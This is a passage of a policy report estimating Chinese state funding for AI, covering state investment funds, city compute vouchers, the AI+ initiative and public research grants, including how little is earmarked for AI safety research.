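The national AI fund is one of many state investors. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) takes these figures, which cover all industries, from the data provider Zerone. An AI start-up that raises money in China now will probably take at least some of it from the state.

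The main funds differ in how much of their money is for AI.

| Fund | Size and stage | How much is for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | ¥100 billion over 15 years, announced February 2025 | AI and robotics; split not public |
| Shenzhen | ¥10 billion, planned in February 2025 | AI and robotics; split not public |
| Guangdong province | More than ¥23 billion across several government funds | Not clear |
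| Shanghai AI Corporate Venture Capital Fund | Initial ¥3 billion, July 2025 | All of it |
| Central state-owned companies' fund | Initial ¥51 billion, October 2025 | One of seven named fields; no share published |
| China Mobile's industry fund | ¥26 billion, set up in 2022 | About 43 of 58 investments, including quantum technology and robotics |
| China Internet Investment Fund | ¥30.1 billion paid in of a planned ¥100 billion | At least 36 of 100 companies |

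The figures for Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangdong come from zhangxinyue, and those for the last two funds come from Sina (新浪网). The sizes aren't comparable, because Beijing's is the amount announced, while the China Internet Investment Fund's ¥30.1 billion is money its partners have already paid in.

Shanghai's fund is the easiest to classify as capability funding, because China Daily's *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025) describes its purpose as developing AI models, training text and computing capacity. The city launched the fund with ¥3 billion at the same World AI Conference where the Global AI Governance Action Plan was issued. The plan called for more investment in safety research but didn't specify an amount.

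Beijing's AI Industry Investment Fund invests more broadly than its name suggests. It has bought a stake in Suanmiao, a developer of computing chips, according to *北京AI产投基金入股3D算力芯片研发商算苗科技*, a notice in the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). The newspaper also reported that in November 2026 the fund took a stake in a start-up, founded that May, whose registered business includes quantum computing as well as AI.

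Hangzhou's investment in 01.AI is closer to adoption funding than to a bet on a model developer. State-backed investors from the city and its Linping district agreed in October 2026 to invest hundreds of millions of yuan in the company, which Kai-Fu Lee founded. By then 01.AI had closed its public model platform. According to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026), it now adapts other companies' open models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, for business customers. In return, 01.AI will move its headquarters to Linping and build a base there to help firms adopt AI. Local governments often want jobs and tax revenue from such deals, and a more capable model is at most a side effect.

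The ¥51 billion fund belongs to a different part of the state. The commission that supervises central state-owned companies initiated it, and China Reform, a state holding company, manages it and plans to contribute about ¥15 billion. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025) lists its fields as AI, aerospace, high-end equipment, quantum technology, and next-generation energy, information and manufacturing. AI's share could plausibly be anything from a few billion yuan to more than half of the fund, so it would be wrong to count either all or none of the ¥51 billion as AI funding.

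China Mobile's fund looks more focused. 新浪网 reports that 74 percent of the companies it has invested in work on AI, quantum technology or robotics. Without its nine quantum companies, the proportion drops to about 59 percent. Both figures are based on the number of companies rather than the amount each received, so they can't show what share of the ¥26 billion went to AI.

State-owned companies also buy shares directly, and these purchases can be larger than any the AI fund has made. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of DeepSeek's second round in autumn 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the total, but earlier reports put it at about ¥105.5 billion, which would make China Mobile's share about ¥8 billion, or 1.5 times the AI fund's known investments combined. China Telecom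 also invested, and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities put in about as much as China Mobile. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also found that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in the round.

China Mobile, which invested ¥8 billion in DeepSeek, has its own revenue and had commercial reasons to want a stake. An estimate limited to government budgets would therefore exclude this investment, which may be the largest single state-linked purchase of AI shares to date.

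### Counting each yuan once

The AI fund and the chip fund together have ¥344.06 billion in committed capital. Their headline sizes add up to ¥404.06 billion, but that sum counts the chip fund's ¥60 billion contribution to the AI fund twice. Even the lower total is too high for AI alone, since the chip fund also supports chips for phones and other products. No public figure separates the chip fund's AI spending from the rest, so the range for capital committed to AI runs from ¥60.06 billion, if the rest of the chip fund contributes nothing to AI, to ¥344.06 billion, if all of it does.

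| What the estimate counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Headline sizes of the chip fund and the AI fund | ¥404.06 billion |
| The same two funds, with the shared ¥60 billion counted once | ¥344.06 billion |
| Committed capital of the AI fund alone | ¥60.06 billion |
| The AI fund's known investments by October 2026 | About ¥5.4 billion |

The largest figure is about 75 times the smallest, although all four describe the same two funds.

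Other funds overlap in the same way. In June 2026 China Telecom and the ¥51 billion central fund set up a new AI fund, 证券时报 reported. Any money the central fund puts into it is already part of the ¥51 billion. Funds can also overlap by investing in the same company. The AI fund, China Mobile's fund and the China Internet Investment Fund all own shares in the robot maker Galbot, and China Mobile's fund led a Galbot funding round of more than $300 million. A database that credits every investor with the full size of each round it joins would count the same dollars more than once.

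Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes the national venture capital guidance fund, which isn't limited to AI. A reader who saw only the headline could mistakenly count the fund's full ¥1 trillion target as AI spending.

The timing of spending matters as much as overlap. The AI fund's capital has to last 13 years, which averages about ¥4.6 billion a year, but funds don't spend evenly. The central fund has five years to invest, extendable by two, and then eight years to manage and sell its holdings. It might therefore invest about ¥10 billion a year until 2030, using up its ¥51 billion, and nothing afterwards. Comparing the full ¥51 billion with one year of research grants would overstate the fund's annual spending in its active years by a factor of about five.

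The last error is to treat share purchases as gifts, when the state receives shares that can gain or lose value. DeepSeek's second round valued the company at about ¥615.5 billion. If the AI fund neither bought nor sold shares in that round, new investors diluted its stake to about 0.23 percent, which would be worth roughly ¥1.4 billion, a paper gain of about ¥400 million in a few months. Wuhan's government did worse with Hongxin, a chip factory that closed in 2021 without selling a chip, as Lim recounts.

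A share purchase still helps a company if the state pays more than other investors would, or if its investment persuades them to invest too. A second investor bought shares in Kling at the same time as the AI fund, and both prices imply that the whole company is worth roughly ¥120 billion, so the fund doesn't seem to have overpaid. Without the fund, though, Kling might have had to sell the shares to someone else for less. If that price would have been 10 percent lower, the state's ¥1.4 billion investment gave Kling about ¥140 million in help.

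## Compute subsidies and the AI+ initiative

Compute vouchers are easier to compare with research grants than share purchases are, because they are gifts. They are also the best-documented subsidy for computing power, though the sums are far smaller than the headline sizes of the investment funds.

### From application to payment

Shenzhen offers a "training voucher" (训力券) to companies, universities and research institutes that spend at least ¥500,000 a year renting AI computing power. Under the application guide from the city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2025), the voucher covers up to half of the contract, or up to 60 percent for a firm less than a year old. No applicant can get more than ¥10 million a year.

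The firm signs a contract with a computing provider on the city's approved list. It then applies online with the contract, a description of the work, audited accounts and tax records. The bureau checks the papers, commissions a verification and publishes the proposed awards so that others can object. It normally issues the voucher within 60 working days. Under the 2025 guide, some contracts signed as early as December 2024 qualified, so part of the money may have gone to firms that would have rented the chips anyway.

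The firm pays its own share of the bill and gives the provider the voucher for the rest, which the provider redeems with the city after finishing the work. Under the bureau's 2026 redemption guide, the provider must submit invoices, proof of the firm's bank transfer, records of the computing and evidence of what the training produced. The city then has another 60 working days to check the claim. It pays no more than half of the final bill (60 percent for a new firm), even if the voucher was worth more. The provider and the firm can't have ownership ties, which makes it harder for related firms to invent a contract and share the subsidy.

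Suppose a three-year-old company signs a ¥12 million contract to train a medical model, and Shenzhen issues a ¥6 million voucher. The training takes less time than planned, so the final bill is ¥9 million. The city and the company each pay the provider ¥4.5 million. The unused ¥1.5 million lapses because a provider can redeem only once for each contract. Anyone who counted vouchers issued would record ¥6 million, perhaps a year before the city paid ¥4.5 million.

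The cap matters more as the bill grows:

| Company's computing bill for the year | Most that Shenzhen pays | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| ¥400,000 | Nothing (below the minimum) | 0% |
| ¥9 million | ¥4.5 million | 50% |
| ¥20 million | ¥10 million | 50% |
| ¥100 million | ¥10 million | 10% |
| ¥1 billion | ¥10 million | 1% |

A voucher can therefore halve the costs of a small developer, but makes almost no difference to a company that trains the largest models.

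Other cities follow similar steps. Shanghai requires detailed proof of use. The sample form from its economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) gives the example of a firm that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 88 percent of that time. Every task on the form has to match a computer log to the second.

### The main city schemes

In July 2025, Shanghai promised ¥600 million in vouchers for compute, ¥300 million for access to existing models, and ¥100 million for training data. The city pays up to 30 percent of a firm's computing rent. With help from a district government, a young, small firm can get up to 100 percent for as long as a year. In July 2024, Hangzhou raised its compute vouchers to ¥250 million a year under measures that run until the end of 2027.

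Shenzhen's guide gives no total because the amount depends on the city's research budget for the year. The usually cited figure of ¥500 million a year comes from a South China Morning Post report, which News Minimalist summarises in *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*.

| Scheme | Date | Compute vouchers promised | Share of the bill and annual cap |
|---|---|---|---|
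| Shenzhen | 2025 rules | ¥500 million a year | 50–60%, up to ¥10 million |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | ¥600 million, no period given | 30% from the city, more with district help |
| Hangzhou | July 2024 to end of 2027 | ¥250 million a year | 30% on Chinese computing equipment, 20% on other; usually up to ¥8 million |
| Beijing (city) | 2026 rules | No total given | 10–50%, up to ¥0.3–30 million per applicant |
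| Beijing E-Town (district) | 2026 rules | ¥100 million a year | 30%, up to ¥20 million |

E-Town, a development zone, has its own compute voucher guide (北京经济技术开发区, 2026). Beijing's 2026 rules limit combined national, city and district support for one contract to half its cost, so firms in E-Town might not receive both the zone's subsidy and the city's in full.

Beijing's past spending is uncertain. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported a city official as saying that Beijing had given nearly 100 companies more than ¥7 billion since 2023 and cut their computing costs by more than 15 percent. That averages ¥70 million a company, more than twice the largest award under the 2026 rules. It would also imply computing bills of up to about ¥47 billion for these firms. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿), so a translator can easily add a zero. A total of ¥700 million, or about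 ¥7 million a company, would fit the caps much better, but no public source confirms it.

Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou together promise ¥1.35 billion a year in compute subsidies, assuming Shanghai's ¥600 million covers one year. That is slightly less than the national AI fund agreed to pay for its small stake in Kling.

More local governments introduced AI subsidies in 2026. Jiangsu province launched three kinds of AI voucher in October, Sina (新浪网) reported. In November, Chongqing offered up to ¥10 million towards computing purchases, according to *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业* (2026) from 华龙网, the city's official news portal. These caps can't be added up to give a total budget, because few applicants reach them and total spending depends on how many apply.

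### Safety in the voucher rules

None of the main city schemes reserves voucher money for safety testing or safety research. Beijing's 2026 rules have four tracks. The most generous pays research institutes up to ¥30 million for work in areas such as AI agents, robots and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The others support large industrial projects, open-source projects and newly registered models. A safety team could apply only if its work fit one of these tracks. In Beijing and Shanghai, vouchers cover chips but not storage, networks or security services. That exclusion is the only place where the two cities' definitions of covered computing use the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

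Shenzhen pays for training a model and for running it to check the results of that training. A team that trained a model to be less deceptive could probably claim the subsidy, but a team that rented chips to test another company's finished model for dangerous abilities probably couldn't, because it wouldn't have trained a model.

Shanghai comes closest to funding frontier safety work, though not through vouchers. Its 2025 measures offer up to half the cost of platforms that serve the AI industry, capped at ¥20 million. Eligible subjects include "safety governance in frontier areas of AI" (人工智能前沿领域安全治理), testing, shared technology and pilot production, but the measures reserve no money specifically for safety. The measures also offer up to ¥50 million for a technical project on general-purpose AI, chips or robots, and up to ¥500 million over three to five years for a new research institute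 under a leading scientist.

Several local governments pay, or propose to pay, firms for complying with existing rules. Hangzhou gives up to ¥500,000 towards testing and related costs when a company registers a generative model with the national internet regulator. A draft policy for Beijing's sub-centre, in the east of the city, would offer up to ¥1 million. Zhuhai's draft measures of March 2025 would raise a firm's compute voucher from 50 to 60 percent of its compute bill after registration. This money supports *anquan* mostly in the regulator's usual sense, so it doesn't count as funding for frontier safety research.

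### Electricity, computing centres and the move west

Chinese cities also subsidise the supply of computing. Electricity subsidies are useful because Chinese AI chips tend to need more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and Trivium China (2025) points out that the extra power use matters little when the government covers the bill.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so every ¥0.10 off the price per kilowatt-hour saves it about ¥88 million, almost as much as E-Town's whole annual budget for compute vouchers. A discount given as a lower tariff may not appear in any government budget.

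Some cities pay subsidies openly. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, offers them for compute, along with "electricity rewards", and is seeking lower electricity tariffs, according to Zhang and Xu (张 and 徐, 2026). Beijing also uses electricity prices as a penalty, and planned in 2026 to charge data centres more if they exceeded its energy limits.

Voucher rules favour Chinese chips too, so part of the state's support for computing is industrial policy for chip makers. Wenzhou's government (温州市人民政府办公室, 2025) recommends paying up to 30 percent of the bill for computing on Chinese equipment and 10 percent for other computing. In 2024 Beijing also drafted a subsidy for buying Chinese-made AI chips, without disclosing the sum (South China Morning Post, *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*).

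Hangzhou subsidises interest on companies' loans for new computing centres that cost at least ¥50 million. The city covers up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest rate, limited to half the interest and ¥10 million a year per company. A company that borrowed ¥500 million at 3 percent would owe ¥15 million in interest in the first year, and Hangzhou would pay at most ¥7.5 million of that. News reports of a "¥500 million government-backed computing centre" could easily refer to a project that receives a ¥7.5 million subsidy.

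City governments also back computing centres directly. Construction of the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform began in September 2023, and a cluster of 3,500 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) came online the following March. By March 2025 the platform had 10,000 petaflops, Beijing Daily (2025) reported. The city wants 200,000 by 2027, including 50,000 that it hoped to add in the second half of 2026, according to Deng (2026). Much of this capacity will be outside the city. Beijing plans to build large clusters in neighbouring Hebei and Tianjin and to draw on regions further west, in partnership with telecoms operators and internet firms, China Daily (2026) reported. Those partners will presumably pay for much of it, but the capacity target doesn't show their share.

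Under the national programme "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), China builds data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper, to serve users on the crowded east coast. The planning commission's guidance for the programme also promoted compute vouchers, which help firms pay for computing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). In July 2026 officials described a decades-long effort to connect the country's computing in one grid that people could use like electricity, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

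According to Lian (廉, 2026), Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125,000 petaflops of computing capacity, and its special funds for computing and AI total ¥128 million a year, including ¥50 million for compute vouchers. The funds work out at about ¥1,000 a year per petaflop, far too little to have built the city's computing centres. Companies, state-owned operators and banks must have paid for most of them, perhaps with other public help.

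China as a whole had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity in 2025, according to industry ministry figures in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). Multiplying that by chip prices would give a rough value for the equipment, but would not show how much the state contributed or how much of the equipment is in use. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, see a growing risk of overcapacity.

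### The AI+ initiative

The State Council (2025) set out the AI+ initiative in August 2025, in a document addressed to every province and ministry. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The proposals include crop breeding, factory software, virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, and companionship for the elderly.

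The main targets are for the use of AI. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council doesn't define the rate or say whether it applies to people, firms or products. Its list of smart devices includes cars, phones, computers and home appliances, so ordinary sales of new phones could help to meet the targets, even though they seem to describe a transformation of the economy.

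The AI+ initiative has no budget of its own. The State Council asks for more "financial and government fiscal support", patient capital and public procurement, but names no sum and creates no fund. Regions and ministries carry out the work, and the planning commission coordinates it. In practice, regions and ministries decide how much of their existing budgets to spend on the initiative and can add money if they have it.

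Under local rules, Hangzhou and its districts share the cost of the city's AI subsidies. Jiangxi's planning and industry departments approve vouchers and its finance department manages the budget, under provincial rules (江西省发展改革委, 2026) that took effect in August 2026. Shenzhen's city and district governments planned to raise ¥4.5 billion for AI policies in 2025 through "multiple channels", a city official said in 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025). That is nine times the reported size of Shenzhen's voucher programme. The plan came six months before the State Council's document.

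Hangzhou presented its 2024 vouchers as part of "AI+" more than a year before the national text came out. Adding an "AI+ budget" to a total that includes local vouchers would therefore count some money twice.

Safety is the last of the document's 14 numbered points. The State Council asks for protection against risks from black-box models (whose workings people can't inspect), hallucinations and algorithmic bias. It also calls for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Xi had that April. An earlier passage on global cooperation says AI should stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". The document doesn't mention loss of control or help with weapons, and it allocates no money to safety.

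Ministries and cities have since turned the initiative into more specific plans. Officials want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, and want to select 1,000 exemplary companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. They also promise better safety and security governance. The energy plan covers the use of AI by power and mining companies, not the supply of electricity to AI data centres, as CSET notes in its translation.

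In its 2025 call for AI+ projects, Shanghai aimed for at least 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 demonstration projects by the end of 2027. In July 2026 the city added subsidies of up to ¥40 million for companies that rent computing power to develop and use industrial AI, Yicai Global (2026) reported. The same measures offer up to ¥20 million for core technology and up to ¥10 million for *anquan* products for industrial models and agents. In a factory, *anquan* probably means protection against hacking and malfunctions more than research on loss of control.

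### How much of the money builds more capable AI

Specialists disagree about what AI+ is for. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes it as a directive to spread AI through every sector. Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that this describes only half of the plan, because the leadership treats frontier research and wide use as "inseparable". Wide use brings in revenue and political support, and better models make further uses possible.

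Johnson has a point, because the State Council document also asks for new model architectures, cheaper training, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. But its headline targets measure AI use, and most of its proposals concern what schools, farms, hospitals and offices should do with AI. Developing AI and spreading its use can support each other, but they may still need separate lines in a budget.

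Vouchers can fund AI capability or adoption, depending on what they let firms buy. Shenzhen's now fund capability, because they pay only for training and checking models. In 2024, 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) also let firms buy access to existing models, and capped most awards at ¥3 million. Model vouchers fund adoption. E-Town's, for example, cover half the cost of using registered models in fields such as medicine, education and tourism, up to ¥5 million. Compute vouchers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and E-Town can fund either capability or adoption, and none of the three publishes how much goes to each.

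| Vouchers | Promised for one year | Type of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, compute | ¥500 million | Capability |
| Shanghai, compute and data | ¥700 million | Could be either |
| Hangzhou, compute | ¥250 million | Could be either |
| E-Town, compute | ¥100 million | Could be either |
| Shanghai, models | ¥300 million | Adoption |
| E-Town, models | ¥100 million | Adoption |

The total is ¥1.95 billion, again treating Shanghai's sums as one year's money. Capability funding is between ¥500 million (about a quarter of the total), if all the unclear vouchers support adoption, and ¥1.55 billion (about four-fifths), if none do. These figures leave out Beijing's city-wide scheme, which leans towards capability but whose total is unknown. Beijing's 2025 rules required at least ¥80 million of computing from applicants in the large-model training track, which only substantial developers could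 meet.

Even the subsidies for AI capability mostly support fairly small models. The Foreign Policy Research Institute judges that vouchers can typically pay for training a specialised model or for some of a start-up's running costs, but not for training a large general-purpose model. When the first vouchers appeared, the analyst Charlie Chai said they would help with cost but not with the scarcity of chips, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*.

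Support for chips and data centres counts as capability funding under this report's definition, although many of the chips will be used to answer customers' questions. Without records of who uses each centre, it is fairest to report this support separately and leave it out of any precise split.

Some of the newer schemes pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that developers usually charge for. Shanghai now also calls its model voucher a "Token voucher". In September 2026 Hubei said it would raise its compute voucher rates and extend them to model and token services, National Business Daily reported. A district of Guangzhou pays up to half of what firms with registered models or algorithms spend on running models or improving their training, according to Chen (2026), in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*. If more places start paying for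 tokens, voucher budgets could grow quickly while adding little to capability funding.

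## Public research grants for AI and for AI safety

Research grants for AI capability and for AI safety can be compared directly because both pay for much the same things, such as staff, equipment and computing time. The sums are small compared with those of the investment funds, but the public record is better because agencies have to publish their topics before anyone can apply.

### The main grant programmes

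The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds basic research, mostly at universities and public institutes. It expected to support nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). The foundation publishes a guide for applicants each December and later lists the title, recipient and direct funding of every award in a public database. Its General Program, where scientists largely propose their own subjects, accounted for 43 percent of its spending in 2018. It also issues special calls on subjects it chooses. The grants understate what the research costs because they can't pay a lead researcher's salary, as Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*.

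The National Key R&D Programs support more applied research. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) sets tasks with technical targets, and teams compete for most of them. Colvin and colleagues traced about ¥22 billion from the 2018 round to 1,216 projects in 62 programmes. No programme was devoted to AI, so AI projects received funding through programmes on other subjects. Calls for proposals often state a central government budget. In 2023, for example, MOST planned ¥375 million for 25 tasks in fields such as public security and the courts, an average of ¥15 million each (*“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑”重点专项2023年度公开项目申报指南*, 2023).

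The national major project on new-generation AI, or "megaproject", is devoted entirely to AI. Its stated goal is for Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to lead the world. The project also covers defence uses and the writing of AI laws and ethical norms. Its 2018 call had a budget of ¥870 million for 16 research tasks.

A new round opened in June 2026, with applications due by 16 July, according to NYU Shanghai's notice, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). Each project can involve up to ten institutions. The official guide to the June call lists six tasks for up to 43 two-year projects, nearly all on AI for scientific research. The biggest task would fund up to 18 projects to build AI agents for fields such as drug discovery, plant breeding and high-energy physics. Other teams would build datasets, storage systems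 and software that runs on Chinese chips.

The guide gives no total budget, but it requires matching funds of at least four times the central grant. A ¥50 million project would therefore receive at most ¥10 million from the central government. The other ¥40 million could come from a company, a university or a local government, and some of that would be state money too. Earlier megaprojects often required only a one-to-one match. An estimate of funding for the same research could be five times as high if it includes matching funds.

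### Two estimates of AI research spending in 2018

The two best-known estimates of China's public spending on AI research are both for 2018, but they differ by a factor of at least 14, mostly because one team extrapolated further than the other.

Acharya and Arnold, at CSET, started with the finance ministry's total for itemised research and development spending by central and local governments that year, which was ¥436.7 billion. Of this, ¥64.9 billion went to basic research and ¥371.8 billion to applied research and development. The ministry doesn't say how much went to AI, so they used a separate programme as a sample of each kind of research.

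For basic research, they searched the foundation's grants by keyword and found 1,268 related to AI, worth 3.1 percent of the grant money in the database. The foundation's own categories put AI at 1.2 percent of General Program funding, or 3.2 percent with automation included. For applied research, they examined 594 sub-projects in 40 calls from the Key R&D Programs. Only 22 met a strict test, which required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. A looser test that also accepted robotics and "smart" systems raised the count to 85. After accounting for the size of each programme and rounding, they estimated AI's share at 3 to 10 percent.

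The rest is multiplication:

- Basic research: 1 to 3 percent of ¥64.9 billion is about ¥0.65–2 billion.
- Applied research and development: 3 to 10 percent of ¥371.8 billion is about ¥11–37 billion.
- Military research: perhaps ¥1.8–19 billion, on the assumption that much of the science spending the ministry left unexplained was military and that AI's share of it was similar.

The total is ¥13.5–57.5 billion, or $2.0–8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold warn that the components are rough inputs and shouldn't be used on their own. They are more confident in ruling out much larger figures. An American general had estimated that all Chinese spending on AI systems would reach $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often repeated this as if it were the government's research budget.

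Colvin and colleagues at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the US Institute for Defense Analyses, instead added up only the awards and budgets they could connect to AI. In the foundation's database, awards under five funding codes for AI subjects came to ¥210 million. A keyword search of the Key R&D Programs found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions the team judged only 11 to be mainly about AI, and these were worth ¥162 million. For the major project, they judged ten of the 16 tasks to be AI research and assumed every task got an equal share of the budget, which gave ¥540 million. The total was ¥912 million, or $138 million.

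Their paper also sets out CSET's figures for the same programmes, which makes it possible to see where the two estimates part.

| What the figure covers, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Science Foundation | $32 million | $18–54 million |
| Key R&D Programs | $24 million | $62–267 million |
| AI major project | $82 million | $131 million |
| These three together | $138 million | $211–452 million |
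| All civilian research | No estimate | $1.7–5.7 billion |
| Civilian and military research | No estimate | $2.0–8.4 billion |

CSET's figure for the same three programmes is 1.5 to 3.3 times as high, mainly because it defined AI more loosely. Colvin and colleagues followed the US government's budget rules, which put each project in a single category, so a robot that learns counts as robotics rather than AI. Even in the US, those rules leave a fair amount of AI work outside the AI category. The 2020 US budget had $654 million in that category and another $319 million of AI work in others.

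Applying these shares to all civilian research then multiplies CSET's figure by roughly 8 to 13. Colvin and colleagues thought this step too uncertain to attempt. The foundation and the Key R&D Programs accounted for only about a tenth of the government's non-defence research spending, and both teams had picked them knowing that they funded AI, so AI's share of the other nine-tenths could easily be smaller.

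Still, $138 million must be well below the true figure, because it leaves out local government funding, matching funds and the regular budgets of universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It isn't strictly a figure for 2018 either, since more than half of it is the major project's budget, which the team assumed would cover the full length of the projects. "A few billion dollars" seems the better guide to the scale of public AI research at the time, while $138 million is a lower bound that counts only traceable funding.

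The lower bound is more useful for a comparison with safety. Nobody has a sample from which to extrapolate a safety share, so safety grants can only be counted by finding them by name. That count is also a lower bound, and dividing it by CSET's extrapolated total, which is a best guess, would make safety's share look smaller than it is.

Neither exercise appears to have a published update for 2025 or 2026. Applying CSET's old shares of 1 to 3 percent to the foundation's 2023 funding of ¥42.8 billion gives ¥0.4–1.3 billion, but AI's share has almost certainly grown since 2018. An update of this part could use the foundation's own records. A Chinese review of the foundation's AI grants, *2023年度人工智能领域国家自然科学基金项目申请与资助情况综述*, tracks applications and awards under its AI code from 2019 to 2023.

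### Safety topics in the calls

China had not made a major state investment in AI safety research by January 2024, according to a Concordia AI report described in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). The article identified one possible sign of change, a grant programme for "generative AI safety and evaluation" that the foundation had announced the month before.

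That description overstated the programme. According to the foundation's guide, a special programme on generative AI, almost certainly the same one, took applications from 18 to 22 January 2024 and offered six projects ¥500,000 each for one year, or ¥3 million in total. Only two of the six topics were about safety or evaluation. The others covered how new abilities emerge in large models, more efficient architectures, cheaper training, and models for industries such as finance and medicine.

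The alignment topic covered methods that make models follow human values, resist attacks and do less harm. Such methods could help prevent loss of control, but also help keep a chatbot within the censors' limits. The evaluation topic was even broader, with "safety and harmlessness" as one of six qualities to test. The others included factual accuracy, logic and the handling of long documents.

If each topic received one project, alignment and evaluation got ¥500,000 each, about $140,000 in total. The programme's safety funding would be ¥3 million based on the label used in the press. A count by topic gives ¥1 million under a broad definition of safety, and either ¥500,000 or nothing under a narrow one.

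Later in 2024 the foundation offered about five grants of ¥2 million each for research on generative AI in business, including a topic on personalised marketing, according to its guide for management science. Those grants run for four years, so they pay the same ¥500,000 a year. Unlike a one-year grant, a four-year grant can support a doctoral student through most of a degree.

A larger programme is the "major research plan on explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods". Explaining how a model reaches its answers is a recognised part of safety research, but most of the plan's 11 topics apply AI to science and engineering, such as designing fusion reactors, imaging semiconductors and building aircraft engines. One topic studies why neural networks behave as they do during training, with the aim of training them better. "Safe decision-making" appears only within a topic on world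 models for robots. According to the foundation's 2026 guide, the plan offers about five grants of around ¥2 million and about four of ¥3–5 million, a total of ¥22–30 million over three years.

The plan had a similar emphasis in 2023. CSET's introduction to a translation of NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) lists medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics as prominent uses. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarizes a similar assessment by Rebecca Arcesati of what appears to be the 2026 call, describing modest grants within a systematic effort to bring AI into scientific discovery. Counting the plan as safety research because "explainable" appears in its title could overstate the safety total by up to ¥30 million.

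Searching for *anquan* would include the science ministry's 2023 call on public security, which has nothing to do with controlling AI. It would also miss a project on interpretability that didn't use the word.

Provincial calls add little support for AI safety research. Zhejiang's 2026 guide for major projects lists eight AI topics, with two projects planned for each. The topics range from robot hands to running large models on mixed hardware, and none is on AI safety. Hunan's 2026 research guide includes the "built-in *anquan*" of large models, but in a single line with new architectures, reasoning and multi-agent systems, so an applicant could satisfy that line without doing any safety work.

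The foundation's 2024 and 2026 AI programmes and the major project's June call list 23 topics or tasks in total, and none mentions loss of control or help with weapons. Alignment is a separate topic only in the ¥3 million programme. The closest topic to agent safety is part of a task in the June call, which covers "poisoned" external tools and errors that grow as they pass between cooperating agents.

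### What the calls miss

Calls on named topics probably account for only a small part of the foundation's support for safety research. Scientists can also apply to the General Program with safety projects that no call has mentioned, such as work on deceptive models. In 2018 the foundation gave 231 General Program projects in AI nearly ¥140 million, about ¥600,000 each. At that rate, a hypothetical 50 safety projects a year would cost ¥30 million, ten times as much as the entire generative AI programme of December 2023. Finding the actual number would require searching the awards database for terms such as "alignment" (对齐) and reading the results, since many of the titles would be about aligning images with text.

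Research output also suggests there is money outside the named calls. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Two small grants that ended in early 2025 can't have paid for that, so university salaries, general grants and companies must cover most of it. The article found no figures for targeted funding. Interest in the question is growing, and Concordia AI listed "AI safety funding" among the subjects of its brief of 15 October 2026.

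Researchers can also do safety research alongside other work. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies interpretability, told Sixth Tone of spending less than 30 percent of the time on safety, partly because of a lack of funding. A grant for an ordinary AI project could therefore pay for some safety research that would not appear in any public record.

### Classifying the June 2026 call

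The guide to the major project's June call describes every task in detail, which makes the call a good test of how much the definition of AI safety matters. The narrow definition below covers frontier AI safety research, and the broad one covers any task whose main purpose is to make AI reliable, safe or secure.

| Task | Most projects | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents for nine scientific fields | 18 | No | No, though the text mentions "safe operation" |
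| Data tools and datasets for ten disciplines | 10 | No | No |
| Data pipelines from major research facilities | 10 | No | No |
| High-speed storage for scientific data | 1 | No | No |
| Programming tools for Chinese hardware | 1 | No | No |
| Finding and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 | Probably not | Yes |

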